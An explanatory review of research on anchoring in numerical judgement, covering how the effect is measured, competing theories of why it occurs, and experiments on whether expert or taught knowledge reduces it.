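# Anchoring in experts and novices: how knowledge, experience and familiarity affect numerical judgement

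## What anchoring is and how its strength is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of numerical estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand, called the anchor. Someone who has just considered a high anchor tends to give a higher estimate than someone who has considered a low one, even when the anchor is plainly irrelevant to the question. Researchers have found the effect in answers to general knowledge questions, house valuations, forecasts and damages awards.

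Studies conflict on whether people who know a subject well resist anchoring better than people who don't. Researchers have tested people with domain expertise (skill or knowledge in the field to which the estimate belongs), people with experience buying and selling the goods in question, and people who merely call themselves familiar with the subject. The results conflict partly because the word "anchoring" covers several experimental procedures and several measures, and experts and novices can differ on one measure but not on another.

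### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports that they had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

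A gap of 20 percentage points means little when set beside a gap of 300 kilometres from some other question. The anchoring index solves this by dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36, so the estimates moved a little more than a third as far as the anchors. The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do.

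An absurdly high anchor may work differently from a merely high one, so Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first asked a calibration group, which saw no anchors, to estimate each quantity. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th. Both anchors were therefore within the range of unprompted answers and equally extreme on every question, which allowed the researchers to pool results across questions with different units. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that 156 Berkeley students took part, 53 in the calibration group and 103 in the anchored group. Estimates shifted towards the anchors on all 15 quantities they judged.

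The typical human value of the index is about 0.49, the baseline used in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which applied classic psychological experiments to an AI language model, gpt-oss-120B. The model's results illustrate the two ends of the scale. Its median index was exactly 0 on familiar general knowledge questions, because it gave the answer it knew whatever the anchor. On questions about invented quantities, which it could not know, the index ran from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. People mostly fall in between, with partial knowledge and partial reliance on the anchor.

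Researchers can also use a group that sees no anchor to measure each anchor's effect separately. Suppose an unanchored group had put the African share at 30 percent. The low anchor of 10 would then have moved estimates 5 points out of a possible 20, a pull of 0.25, and the high anchor of 65 would have moved them 15 points out of a possible 35, a pull of 0.43. Without such a group, researchers can measure only the gap between the two anchored groups.

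### Standard and basic procedures

Most experiments follow the two steps of the wheel study, in which participants compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, used this procedure in an online quiz with 78 participants. For one question, some participants judged whether the shortest distance between Russia and the United States is shorter or longer than 2 kilometres, while others compared it with 7 kilometres. On the next screen, they estimated the distance, which is actually 4 kilometres. High anchors produced reliably higher estimates than low ones on 14 of the 17 questions analysed, even though the researchers had explained anchoring to the participants at the start and asked them not to let the anchors influence them. The effect was strongest for the percentage of smokers in Germany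 and absent for the length of the Danube, the size of a football field and the price of a new car. However, scores for how susceptible each individual was to anchoring had a reliability close to zero.

Asking people to compare the anchor with the quantity they are estimating in effect tells them to treat it as a possible answer, which leaves some doubt about what such experiments show. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) examined whether an uninformative number can influence estimates when participants are not asked to make that comparison. They called this effect basic anchoring.

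In one experiment, 549 students copied an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935 from a sticky note and later estimated how many physicians the local Yellow Pages listed. In between, some only checked the colour of the ink, some checked whether the number was greater than 1920 or 1940, and one group made the full comparison, judging whether there were more or fewer physicians than the number. The size of the effect, expressed as a correlation (0.1 counts as small, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as large), was 0.48 after the full comparison, 0.29 after the check against 1920 or 1940, and 0.16 after the ink check. Most of the strength of standard anchoring thus seems to depend on the comparison, with a weaker effect when people merely attend to a number. Of the students given an identification number, 79 percent reported that it had not affected their answer, yet they estimated 322 physicians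 on average, against 221 in the control group.

Anchors also differ in whether they are informative. The number on a wheel of fortune appears random to the participant, so any movement towards it is an error. The asking price of a house is informative because sellers usually base it partly on what the house is worth, so a buyer has good reason to consider it. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that it is unsurprising for people to use such a number. This complicates comparisons between experts and novices, because an expert may also be better at telling which anchors are worth using.

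### Weight of advice

Advice is the plainest case of an informative anchor, and researchers who study it use a measure of their own. In the usual experiment a person gives a first estimate, receives someone else's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

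A pathologist might estimate that 40 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then settle on 50 percent after a computer program suggests 60. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, which means the pathologist gave the two estimates equal weight. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), who gave pathologists this task in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that the measure resembles the anchoring index. The main difference is that the index compares groups who saw different anchors, while the weight of advice compares one person's first and final estimates.

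The formula gives a negative value when a person moves away from the advice and a value above 1 when they overshoot it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, the weight can be very large. For example, a pathologist who says 40, hears 41 and ends at 45 gets a weight of 5. Many researchers move values outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, which, as Rosbach and colleagues warn, can hide the true extent of the anchoring.

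A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) put the average weight of advice at 0.39, according to Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. The average is a little misleading because people's values tend to cluster at 0 (keeping their own answer), 0.5 (splitting the difference) and 1 (switching to the advice). Researchers in this field usually complain that people move too little, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain why. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their average is usually more accurate than either one, so a weight of 0.5 would be about right.

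The best weight to give advice also depends on the skill of the person receiving it. For two unbiased estimates with independent errors, that weight is the variance of one's own error divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose the adviser's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. An expert whose own errors have a standard deviation of 5 should give the advice a weight of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, while a novice with a standard deviation of 20 should give it 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. An expert who moves less than a novice may therefore just be weighing the evidence properly, so a lower weight of advice among experts is, on its own, weak evidence that expertise protects against bias.

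### What it takes to show that expertise matters

A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. Saying that expertise moderates anchoring means that the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates is smaller among experts than among novices. Statisticians call this an interaction between the anchor and expertise, and they test it by comparing the two gaps directly.

Better accuracy among experts does not establish it. Imagine a river that is 1,000 kilometres long and anchors of 500 and 1,500 kilometres:

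| Group | Estimate after 500 | Estimate after 1,500 | Anchoring index | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,100 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 300 |
| Experts | 800 | 1,200 | 0.4 | 200 |
| People with a firm but wrong belief | 1,700 | 1,800 | 0.1 | 750 |

In this invented example, the experts' estimates are closer to the truth than the novices', but the anchors shift both groups' estimates by the same amount. The people in the last row are very poor at geography but barely anchored. *The Trouble with Deviation Scores* discusses another problem with scores based on distance from the truth, which is that they mix a shift in the average estimate with a change in how widely the estimates scatter. Experts' estimates usually scatter less, so experts can look less biased on such a score even when the anchor has shifted their average just as much.

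Another common mistake is to find a significant effect among novices but not among experts, and conclude that expertise made the difference. Experts are hard to recruit, and a small sample can miss an effect as large as the one in the bigger group. Wilson and colleagues avoided this mistake in their first experiment by testing the interaction between anchor and knowledge. They had 116 students draw a slip of paper from a bag. In the anchored groups the slip always bore the number 1,930, and in the control group it let the student skip a round. All the students then estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, which was 159 at the time, and rated how much they knew about the subject. The interaction was significant (p < .04), and the anchor raised estimates only among students low in knowledge. The analysis is a good model, but the evidence is modest because the experiment used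 only one question and measured knowledge by the students' own ratings, given after they had answered.

### How large the effect is, and what shrinks it

Schley and Weingarten (2026) gathered 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the widest survey of the evidence. The 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one had an average of g = 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), where g is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. If the estimates follow a bell curve, this means that about four in five people who saw the high anchor gave a higher estimate than the average person who saw the low one. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, which means that striking results are more likely to be published, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it.

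This statistic can mislead when comparing experts with novices. Suppose the novices in the river example have a standard deviation of 500 kilometres and the experts one of 250. The same shift of 400 kilometres is then 0.8 standard deviations for novices and 1.6 for experts, so the experts seem twice as anchored only because they agree more with one another. The anchoring index would be 0.4 for both groups.

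The average also conceals a great deal of variety. About 94 percent of the variation between the effect sizes reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Schley and Weingarten linked several conditions to smaller effects, or to none:

- numbers that people saw only in passing, with no comparison (which casts some doubt on how far basic anchoring reaches)
- anchors on a different dimension from the answer, such as a length before a price
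- random numbers
- payment for accuracy
- interventions meant to counter the bias

They also found that it mattered whether the anchor gave directional information, such as a hint that the truth lies above it.

These are comparisons between studies, and studies that pay for accuracy may differ from the rest in other ways too. A metastudy avoids this problem by varying many features of the design at once in a single large experiment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. The effect grew when people had to do a second mental task at the same time and when the anchors were more extreme. It shrank with attempts at debiasing and with anchors that were less informative about the answer. Payment made little or no difference, which agrees with the wheel study of 1974 and suggests that the link in the meta-analysis came from some other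 feature of the studies that paid. Directional information, the precision of the anchor and a page break between anchor and estimate also had small or null effects.

It is less clear whether knowledge moderates anchoring. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier preprint that combined the meta-analysis with the metastudy, listed knowledge as a moderator in both, but the published summary of the meta-analysis does not list it. In the metastudy, greater "subjective knowledge" predicted smaller anchoring. That wording suggests that the researchers measured how much people thought they knew and did not manipulate it. If so, the result is a correlation. People who feel sure of a subject may know more about it, but they may also be more stubborn or more careful, and any of these could keep their estimates away from the anchor. Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which the researchers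 decide which participants to teach about the subject before anyone sees a number.

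## Why knowledge might weaken an anchor

Psychologists disagree about how anchors work, and whether teaching people about a subject should protect them depends on which explanation is right. Some think people start from the anchor and stop adjusting their estimate too early. Others think the anchor affects what people remember, how they use the units, or how they weigh the evidence. Most of these theories imply, for different reasons, that experts should be harder to anchor, but under one of them knowledge could make the effect stronger.

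### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this adjustment as a loop. People check whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, move some distance and check again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich found that people adjust too little even from anchors they come up with themselves. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, for instance, may start from 100°C and work downwards, but stop too soon.

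People stop adjusting too early partly because they consider a wide range of values plausible, as Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) explain. They stop at the first plausible value they reach, which is at the bottom of the range after a low anchor and at the top after a high one. Suppose a novice thinks a river could be anywhere from 500 to 1,500 kilometres long, and an expert thinks 900 to 1,100. After anchors of 200 and 3,000 kilometres, the novice answers 500 and 1,500, an anchoring index of 1,000/2,800, or 0.36. The expert answers 900 and 1,100, an index of 0.07. In this example, the index depends only on the width of the range, even if the range excludes the river's true length.

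The same rule does not protect experts from an anchor inside their own range. If the anchors are 950 and 1,050 kilometres, the expert finds either one plausible at the first check and stops there, so the index is 1.

If people move away from the anchor step by step, as this account holds, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated river lengths after a hint that the true length was above or below some number, and half of them had only about two minutes for the whole list. High anchors raised estimates by 1,629 kilometres relative to low ones with the time limit and by 1,507 kilometres without it, a difference well within chance. In another, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions.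 Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, against 9.9 for the others, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

Two of the four experiments are weak tests of whether time pressure increases anchoring, because they produced no ordinary anchoring. When 290 people marked the distances between cities on a line, their estimates shifted away from the anchors, and when 60 people chose between two possible counts of letters, the hints had no reliable effect. The other two experiments produced large anchoring effects but showed no effect of time pressure. Röseler and colleagues concluded that people do not simply move in one direction away from the anchor, and suggested that they may go back and forth.

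They did not measure expertise, and the prediction about experts doesn't depend on the direction in which people adjust. Someone who moves back and forth but stops only at a plausible value still ends up inside the plausible range, so the width of that range limits how far apart two anchors can push their estimates.

### Selective accessibility

An older objection to the adjustment account comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's data. Only 15 percent of the calibration group had given estimates below the low anchor, and 15 percent above the high one, yet a much larger share of the people who saw an anchor judged that the true value lay beyond it, so the comparison alone had changed what they thought. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, point out that these people had not yet given any estimate, so they had nothing to adjust.

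The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed the selective accessibility model to explain anchoring. To judge whether the average temperature in Germany is higher or lower than 20°C, people consider whether it could be 20°C and recall things that fit, such as hot summer days. Those memories then come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate. In one of their experiments, people who had compared the temperature with 20°C were quicker to recognise words like "hot" and "sun", while those who had compared it with 5°C were quicker with "cold" and "snow". The effect also seems to be specific to the quantity compared. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* describes how an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted estimates of its height but affected estimates of its width much less.

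On this account, expertise could weaken or strengthen an anchor. An expert who knows the answer can recall it, but one who knows the subject well without knowing the answer has to construct an estimate, and has more knowledge that the comparison with the anchor can bring to mind.

Chapman and Johnson tested the second possibility with 234 undergraduates. Half listed things they did that improved or threatened their health, and half listed things that made them more or less vulnerable to property crime. Later, most of them saw a high or low anchor and estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer in the next ten years, and how many people in Chicago would be victims of property crime in the next year. On the health question, the anchors had a stronger effect on the students who had listed health habits (p < .05). On the crime question, the difference was in the same direction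 but was not significant.

Chapman and Johnson distinguish this from expertise. Listing one's habits brings more facts to mind, some of them contradictory, without making any of them more precise. A student who has just written down "I smoke" and "I run" knows no more about national mortality than before. The experiment therefore shows a danger of having a lot of loosely relevant knowledge, and is only indirect evidence about professionals.

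Other experiments in the same paper suggest how knowledge could help. Asking people to think of ways the answer might differ from the anchor greatly reduced anchoring, while asking them to think of similarities had no effect, presumably because they were already doing so. An expert who readily thinks of objections may not need to be prompted.

The account also implies that knowledge should matter differently when people see a number without comparing it with the quantity, because the comparison starts the search of memory. Englich (2008), in *When knowledge matters*, did find that available knowledge affects standard and basic anchoring differently.

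However, the direct evidence for selective accessibility has weakened. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate one of its key results, and Štěpán Bahník found in 2021 that anchoring does not bring to mind examples associated with the anchor's value. Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*. They tracked the eyes of 97 participants at Tsinghua University who answered general knowledge questions, priced products from pictures and reviews, and estimated quantities in images. When judging products and images, participants who had an anchor moved their eyes about 17 percent more often and spent about a fifth less time looking at the relevant areas. Yu and colleagues interpreted this as a search for information that fits the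 anchor. In a second experiment, 31 people saw anchors at various distances from typical answers. With more distant anchors, they adjusted further, took longer, felt less confident and had wider pupils, a sign of mental effort. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of insufficient adjustment.

Neither inference is very secure. Participants with an anchor had already considered each item during the comparison, which may be why they searched it faster. On nearly any account, estimates have to move further from a distant anchor, so larger adjustments don't support one account over the others. In the first experiment, participants' pupils widened only for the products, and that effect was only marginally significant (p = .086).

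The result most relevant to experts is for the price of toilet paper, the only one of the 21 questions in the first experiment on which the anchors made no significant difference. The average estimate was 24 after the low anchor and 28 after the high one (p = .306). Yu and colleagues suggest that the participants knew the price well and would accept only a narrow range, which is what insufficient adjustment implies. However, this is only one product, the explanation was added afterwards, and the researchers did not measure how familiar participants were with the product.

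### Scale distortion

According to a theory from 2012, an anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs about what they are judging. Someone might have a clear picture of a giraffe and have to give its weight in kilograms. If they have just thought about a much lighter animal, 1,000 kilograms seems enormous, so they choose a smaller number, even though they picture the giraffe as being just as heavy as before.

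If this is right, knowing what the numbers mean protects people from an anchor, and knowing about giraffes is not enough. Psychologists distinguish mapping knowledge, or how items rank against one another, from metric knowledge, or the typical values, range and distribution of a quantity. A zookeeper who can rank every animal by weight but has never read a scale should be as easy to anchor as a visitor, whereas one who weighs animals every week has reference points in kilograms that a stray number will hardly shift. If the researcher asked for the answer in another form, such as by having people pick an object as heavy as the giraffe, the anchor's effect should vanish for experts and novices alike.

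In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), Bahník asked people twelve questions about other values on the same scale after the anchor and before the estimate. If anchors work by distorting the scale, the most recent numbers should matter most. But the anchors still influenced the estimates, while the number that people considered just before estimating had no considerable effect. This is hard to reconcile with scale distortion as the main cause of anchoring, though people may still sometimes shift how they use a scale.

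### Bayesian weighting

Anchoring need not be a mistake at all. On the Bayesian account, someone unsure of an answer treats the anchor like an adviser's estimate and weights it by the same formula:

weight on the anchor = s² / (s² + a²)

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the person's own belief and a is the error they attribute to the anchor. Suppose a novice and an expert both believe that a quantity is about 200, then see an anchor of 300 and attribute an error of 40 to it. The novice's belief has a spread of 40, so the weight on the anchor is 1,600/3,200 = 0.5 and the novice moves 50 points, to 250. The expert's belief has a spread of 10, so the weight is 100/1,700, or about 0.06, and the expert moves only about 6 points.

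Experts may also judge the anchor differently from novices. A valuer who recognises that a price comes from a careful survey might assume its error is only 5. If the valuer's own estimate has a spread of 10, the valuer should then give the price a weight of 100/125 = 0.8 and move further towards it than the novice.

A number known to be random has in effect an infinite error, so the formula gives it no weight, however much the person knows. If participants in the wheel of fortune study were following the formula, their anchoring index of 0.36 means that they treated the wheel's number as having an error only about a third larger than the spread of their own beliefs, as though it were an estimate from a fairly well-informed acquaintance.

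People respond to how informative an anchor is, since random numbers and less informative anchors had weaker effects in the large surveys. But Chapman and Johnson found anchoring even with openly random numbers, including among people who considered the number uninformative. Bayesian weighting is therefore a better description of how people should use anchors than of how they do.

A variant of the idea treats the anchor as the starting belief and the person's knowledge as the evidence. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) models adjustment this way, with people starting from a belief concentrated around the anchor and updating it. More precise knowledge would again reduce the anchor's influence on the final estimate.

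### The resource-rational account

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask how a person with limited time ought to make an estimate. In their model, the person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change, up or down, which they are more likely to accept if the new value is more plausible given what they know. After enough steps the estimate no longer depends on the starting point, but each step takes time. The person therefore takes the number of steps that minimises the combined penalty for time spent and expected error. This number is small, so some of the anchor's influence remains.

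Each step helps an expert more, because an expert's belief has a steep peak and the model rejects most changes in the wrong direction. A novice's belief is nearly flat, so the model accepts changes in the wrong direction almost as often as changes in the right one, and many of the steps cancel out.

The model reproduces the general pattern well. When fitted to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions, it gives an average anchoring index of 0.53, compared with 0.48 in the data, and larger indices for quantities people were less certain about.

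Lieder and colleagues also simulated Wilson and colleagues' experiment on the number of countries in the United Nations, in which the anchor affected only students who rated their knowledge low. They recruited 60 people online, measured their beliefs and split them by how much they said they knew. In the simulation, the same anchor moved the low-knowledge group's estimate from about 45 to 252 and the high-knowledge group's from 185 to 163.

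This match shows that the model can produce the effect of knowledge, but not that it would have predicted it, because Lieder and colleagues fitted the number and size of the steps to the experiment they were explaining. The average fitted step was 488 units, compared with 22 for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. The match is also less impressive because the spreads of the two groups' beliefs were not very different (45 and 35), while their typical answers differed far more (46 and 185, where the truth was 193).

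Röseler and colleagues' results also count against this account. Its steps can go in either direction, but it still implies that hurried people take fewer of them and stay closer to the anchor. Lieder and colleagues found this effect in a separate experiment, though Röseler and colleagues doubt that its unusual procedure measured anchoring.

### Where the accounts disagree about experts

All five accounts allow an expert with a sharp belief, expressed in familiar units, to resist a distant anchor, so finding that experts do resist one can't decide between them. Other cases are more revealing:

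| Account | Anchor inside the expert's plausible range | Number the expert knows to be random | Many new facts, but no better idea of typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Expert keeps the anchor | Weak pull if the range is narrow | No change |
| Selective accessibility | Strong pull, unless the expert recalls the answer | Pull remains | Stronger pull |
| Scale distortion | Pull only if unsure of the units | Pull only if unsure of the units | No change |
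| Bayesian weighting | Same small share of the distance as for a far anchor | No pull | Little change |
| Resource-rational | Same small share of the distance as for a far anchor | Weak pull | Little change |

The plausibility of an anchor also complicates experimental design. Researchers usually show experts and novices the same pair of anchors, but a number that a novice finds plausible may be absurd to an expert. A difference between the groups may therefore reflect how plausible each found the anchors as much as how they think. Researchers can test the effect of new facts directly by teaching some participants typical values and others only facts or rankings before anyone sees an anchor.

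## Experiments that teach people about a subject first

Researchers can test whether knowledge itself weakens an anchor's effect by teaching a subject to a randomly chosen group of people who know little about it, leaving the others untaught, and then showing everyone the same anchors. If the anchors' effect differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the lesson.

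In most of these experiments, teaching people about the subject first weakens anchoring, but not every lesson does. The effect seems to depend on whether people learn what sort of numbers to expect.

### Metric and mapping knowledge

*Metrics and Mappings* (Brown and Siegler, 1993) introduced the distinction between metric knowledge, which concerns typical values, and mapping knowledge, which concerns order. For country populations, metric knowledge includes the fact that nearly all countries have between 1 million and 500 million people, and mapping knowledge includes the fact that Germany has more people than France but fewer than Russia. Someone who knows only the order might put Germany at 8 million or 800 million, with France and Russia adjusted to match. With only the typical values, a person would give a sensible number for Germany but might give a larger one for Norway.

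Brown and Siegler (1991), in *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, asked 24 students to estimate the populations of 99 countries. The students then learned the true populations of 24 of these countries and estimated all 99 again. On the 75 countries they hadn't studied, their typical error fell by 48 percent, from 20.9 million to 10.9 million. Brown and Siegler had also expected the students to rank the countries more accurately, but the correlation between the estimated and true rankings (1 means a perfect ordering and 0 no relation) hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.43. The students had learned how large countries tend to be without learning which ones are large, and the distinction between these two kinds of knowledge came out of this experiment.

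Facts chosen for the purpose can improve rankings too. In a second experiment, the students believed that European countries are quite large and Asian ones quite small. Their rankings improved when the facts consistently contradicted this belief and got worse when the facts consistently confirmed it.

Metric knowledge also seems to last. Students who had learned the populations of 24 countries still gave better estimates for the other 75 countries four months later. The benefit was as large as on the first day, even though the students had forgotten the populations they learned.

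Nobody in these experiments saw an anchor, so the results show that the lessons made people more accurate, but not that the lessons made people harder to anchor.

### Teaching the populations of African countries

*Exploring the relationship between knowledge and anchoring effects* (Smith, 2011) found that students who had studied a list of countries' populations were less influenced by anchors than students who had studied the countries' capitals. The 52 psychology students had two minutes to study a list of 12 African countries. One group saw each country's population, from largest to smallest, and the other saw its capital city. Both groups then estimated the populations of six countries from their list and six new ones. Before each estimate, they judged whether the population was more or less than an anchor of either 2 million or 150 million, which they had read was random and arbitrary.

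People who know little about populations give wildly different answers, and one guess of a billion can swamp an average. The researchers therefore scored each estimate on a logarithmic scale:

signed error = log₁₀(estimate / true value)

For a country of 20 million people, estimates of 2, 10, 20, 40 and 200 million score −1, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 1. The anchoring effect is a student's average score after high anchors minus their average score after low ones. A difference of 1 means that, relative to the truth, the student's estimates were ten times as large after high anchors. Because scores can be negative, estimates that scatter evenly above and below the truth cancel out in the average.

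The students who had studied populations were much less anchored than those who had studied capitals (p < .001 for the interaction). The reduction was about as large for countries that were not on the study list as for those that were. The students could not have remembered answers they hadn't studied, so they must have learned something about African populations in general.

The students who had studied populations might simply have learned that 2 million was too low and 150 million too high, since both anchors were outside the range of populations on the list. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the estimates above the low anchor or below the high one, which made up 82 percent of the total. These students were still less anchored (p < .001), so they had learned more than whether the answer was above or below the anchor. The check is imperfect because the groups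 are no longer strictly comparable once some answers are removed. However, answers on the wrong side of an anchor widen the gap between the estimates made after the high and low anchors, and the less informed group probably gave more of them. Removing them should therefore have made that group look less anchored, which makes the remaining difference more convincing.

To see which kind of knowledge had carried over, the researchers also measured metric knowledge by the average absolute logarithmic error and mapping knowledge by how well each student ranked the countries. The students who had studied populations made smaller errors on both old and new countries, but ranked only the old ones better. This agrees with Brown and Siegler's findings and suggests that it was metric knowledge that protected the students on the new countries.

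Students with larger errors were also more anchored, while their rankings made no difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated the errors from the same estimates that the anchors had influenced. The anchors, 2 million and 150 million, are both far from the population of most African countries, so a student who was strongly drawn to them would have large errors for that reason alone.

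### Figures without rankings, and rankings without figures

A better test is to teach the two kinds of knowledge separately. In a further experiment, 106 students studied the names of 16 African countries, along with different information in each of four groups:

| Group | What the students studied | Knowledge taught |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Each country with its population, from largest to smallest | Metric and mapping |
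| Distribution | The countries in random order, and a separate list of the populations | Metric |
| Rank order | The countries from most to least populous, with no figures | Mapping |
| None | Each country with its capital city | Neither |

The anchors were now 8 million and 70 million, less extreme than in the first experiment, so that students who had seen the figures could not just dismiss the anchors as far too low or too high. Each student saw only one anchor and estimated the populations of six countries from the list.

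The distribution group (p = .01) and the full group (p = .04) were both less anchored than the rank-order group. The rank-order students did learn from their lesson, since they ranked the countries better than the students who had studied capitals, but were anchored about as strongly as they were (p = .32). Smith concluded that metric knowledge reduces anchoring but mapping knowledge does not.

Surprisingly, the full group did no better than the distribution group (p = .59), even though the full group had seen the correct answers a few minutes earlier and the distribution group had seen only the figures, without knowing which belonged to which country. But the experiment had only about 13 students for each combination of lesson and anchor, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage. For the same reason, the comparison between the full group and the rank-order group is not very secure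 either.

The researchers also tried to teach a fifth group metric knowledge in another way. The lesson did not make these students' estimates more accurate, and the students were anchored about as strongly as the rank-order group, so the researchers reported the fifth group only in a footnote. This fits the theory, since students who gained no metric knowledge were not protected from anchoring. But it also means the researchers decided which lessons counted as teaching metric knowledge partly by looking at the results.

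It makes sense that a ranking alone doesn't help, because knowing that Ethiopia has more people than Ghana doesn't tell you whether either has more than 70 million. A ranking becomes useful once you know at least one figure. Brown and Siegler give the example of someone who recalls that Japan has about 120 million people and believes that Malaysia has fewer, so can rule out anything above 120 million for Malaysia. The experiment shows that knowing a ranking doesn't protect people who know no figures, but experts usually know many figures in their field, so their sense of how things rank may still be useful.

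### Other lessons, and a study without one

Smith found a similar result in another experiment, where students who had studied a list of new car prices were less anchored than students who had studied irrelevant information. *Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013) reports four studies that used a variety of materials and procedures. In the last, giving some participants information designed to increase their knowledge also reduced anchoring.

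Their other studies measured knowledge that people already had. In one, participants from the United States and India tended to be less anchored on questions about their own country than on questions about the other. Each group served as experts on one set of questions and novices on the other, so a general difference between Americans and Indians can't explain the result. But people also care more about their own country and have probably seen some of the exact figures in the news.

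When Smith measured knowledge in his dissertation instead of teaching it, he unexpectedly found no relationship between any of his measures and anchoring. This need not contradict his experiments. Weber and Röseler found that scores for individual susceptibility to anchoring had a reliability close to zero, and scores that rank people so inconsistently can't correlate well with anything else. Comparing group averages avoids this problem because the errors in individual scores largely cancel out. The students may also have differed too little in what they knew, whereas a lesson creates a large difference within minutes.

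### Knowing which answers to rule out

Even a little knowledge can weaken an anchor. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Numeric judgments under uncertainty*, asked people about "Xiang Long", which does not exist. People who believed that Xiang Long was a person were less anchored than people who did not know whether it was a person, a place or a cultural possession. Because there was no true value to remember, the first group could only use what they knew about people in general, such as how tall or old a person can be.

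Across these studies, the less participants knew, the closer their estimates were to the anchor. Mussweiler and Strack attributed this to how plausible the anchors seemed. A number that is absurd for a person may be reasonable for a city or a temple, so people who don't know which one they are judging have less reason to reject it. The same pattern appeared when participants controlled the choice of anchors, so it does not depend on researchers having picked numbers that only better-informed people would find strange.

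Another small piece of knowledge is whether the true value is above or below the anchor. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) gave 249 students ten general knowledge questions. Some students answered the usual comparison question, such as whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles. Others instead read that it is longer. The average anchoring index was 0.51 for students who did not know the direction and 0.32 for those who did (p = .001).

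Part of this reduction may occur simply because people learn which direction to adjust from the anchor. Suppose that after an anchor of 1,200 miles, half the students guess 1,800 and the other half wrongly go down to 1,000, for an average of 1,400. After an anchor of 3,500 miles, half guess 2,900 and half wrongly go up to 3,900, for an average of 3,400. The anchoring index is 2,000/2,300, or 0.87. If everyone knows the right direction and moves just as far as before, the guesses of 1,000 and 3,900 become 1,400 and 3,100. The averages are then 1,600 and 3,000, and the index falls to 1,400/2,300, or 0.61. Simmons and colleagues similarly suggested that telling people the direction stops them adjusting the wrong way.

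The students who knew the direction read a statement instead of answering a question, so they may never have considered whether the anchor could be the answer. According to the selective accessibility model, that comparison causes much of the anchoring effect. If so, leaving it out might have weakened the effect even without the information about direction.

Simmons and colleagues were mainly interested in effort, so they offered half of the students a chance to win $100 for the most accurate answers. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew which direction to adjust, but made no difference among those who didn't (p = .80). In a separate experiment, 179 students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after seeing an anchor of 1,200 miles. When they knew the direction, 51 percent thought they had moved too little from the anchor, compared with 27 percent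 when they didn't. Someone who is unsure which way to adjust may well respond to a prize by moving back towards the anchor.

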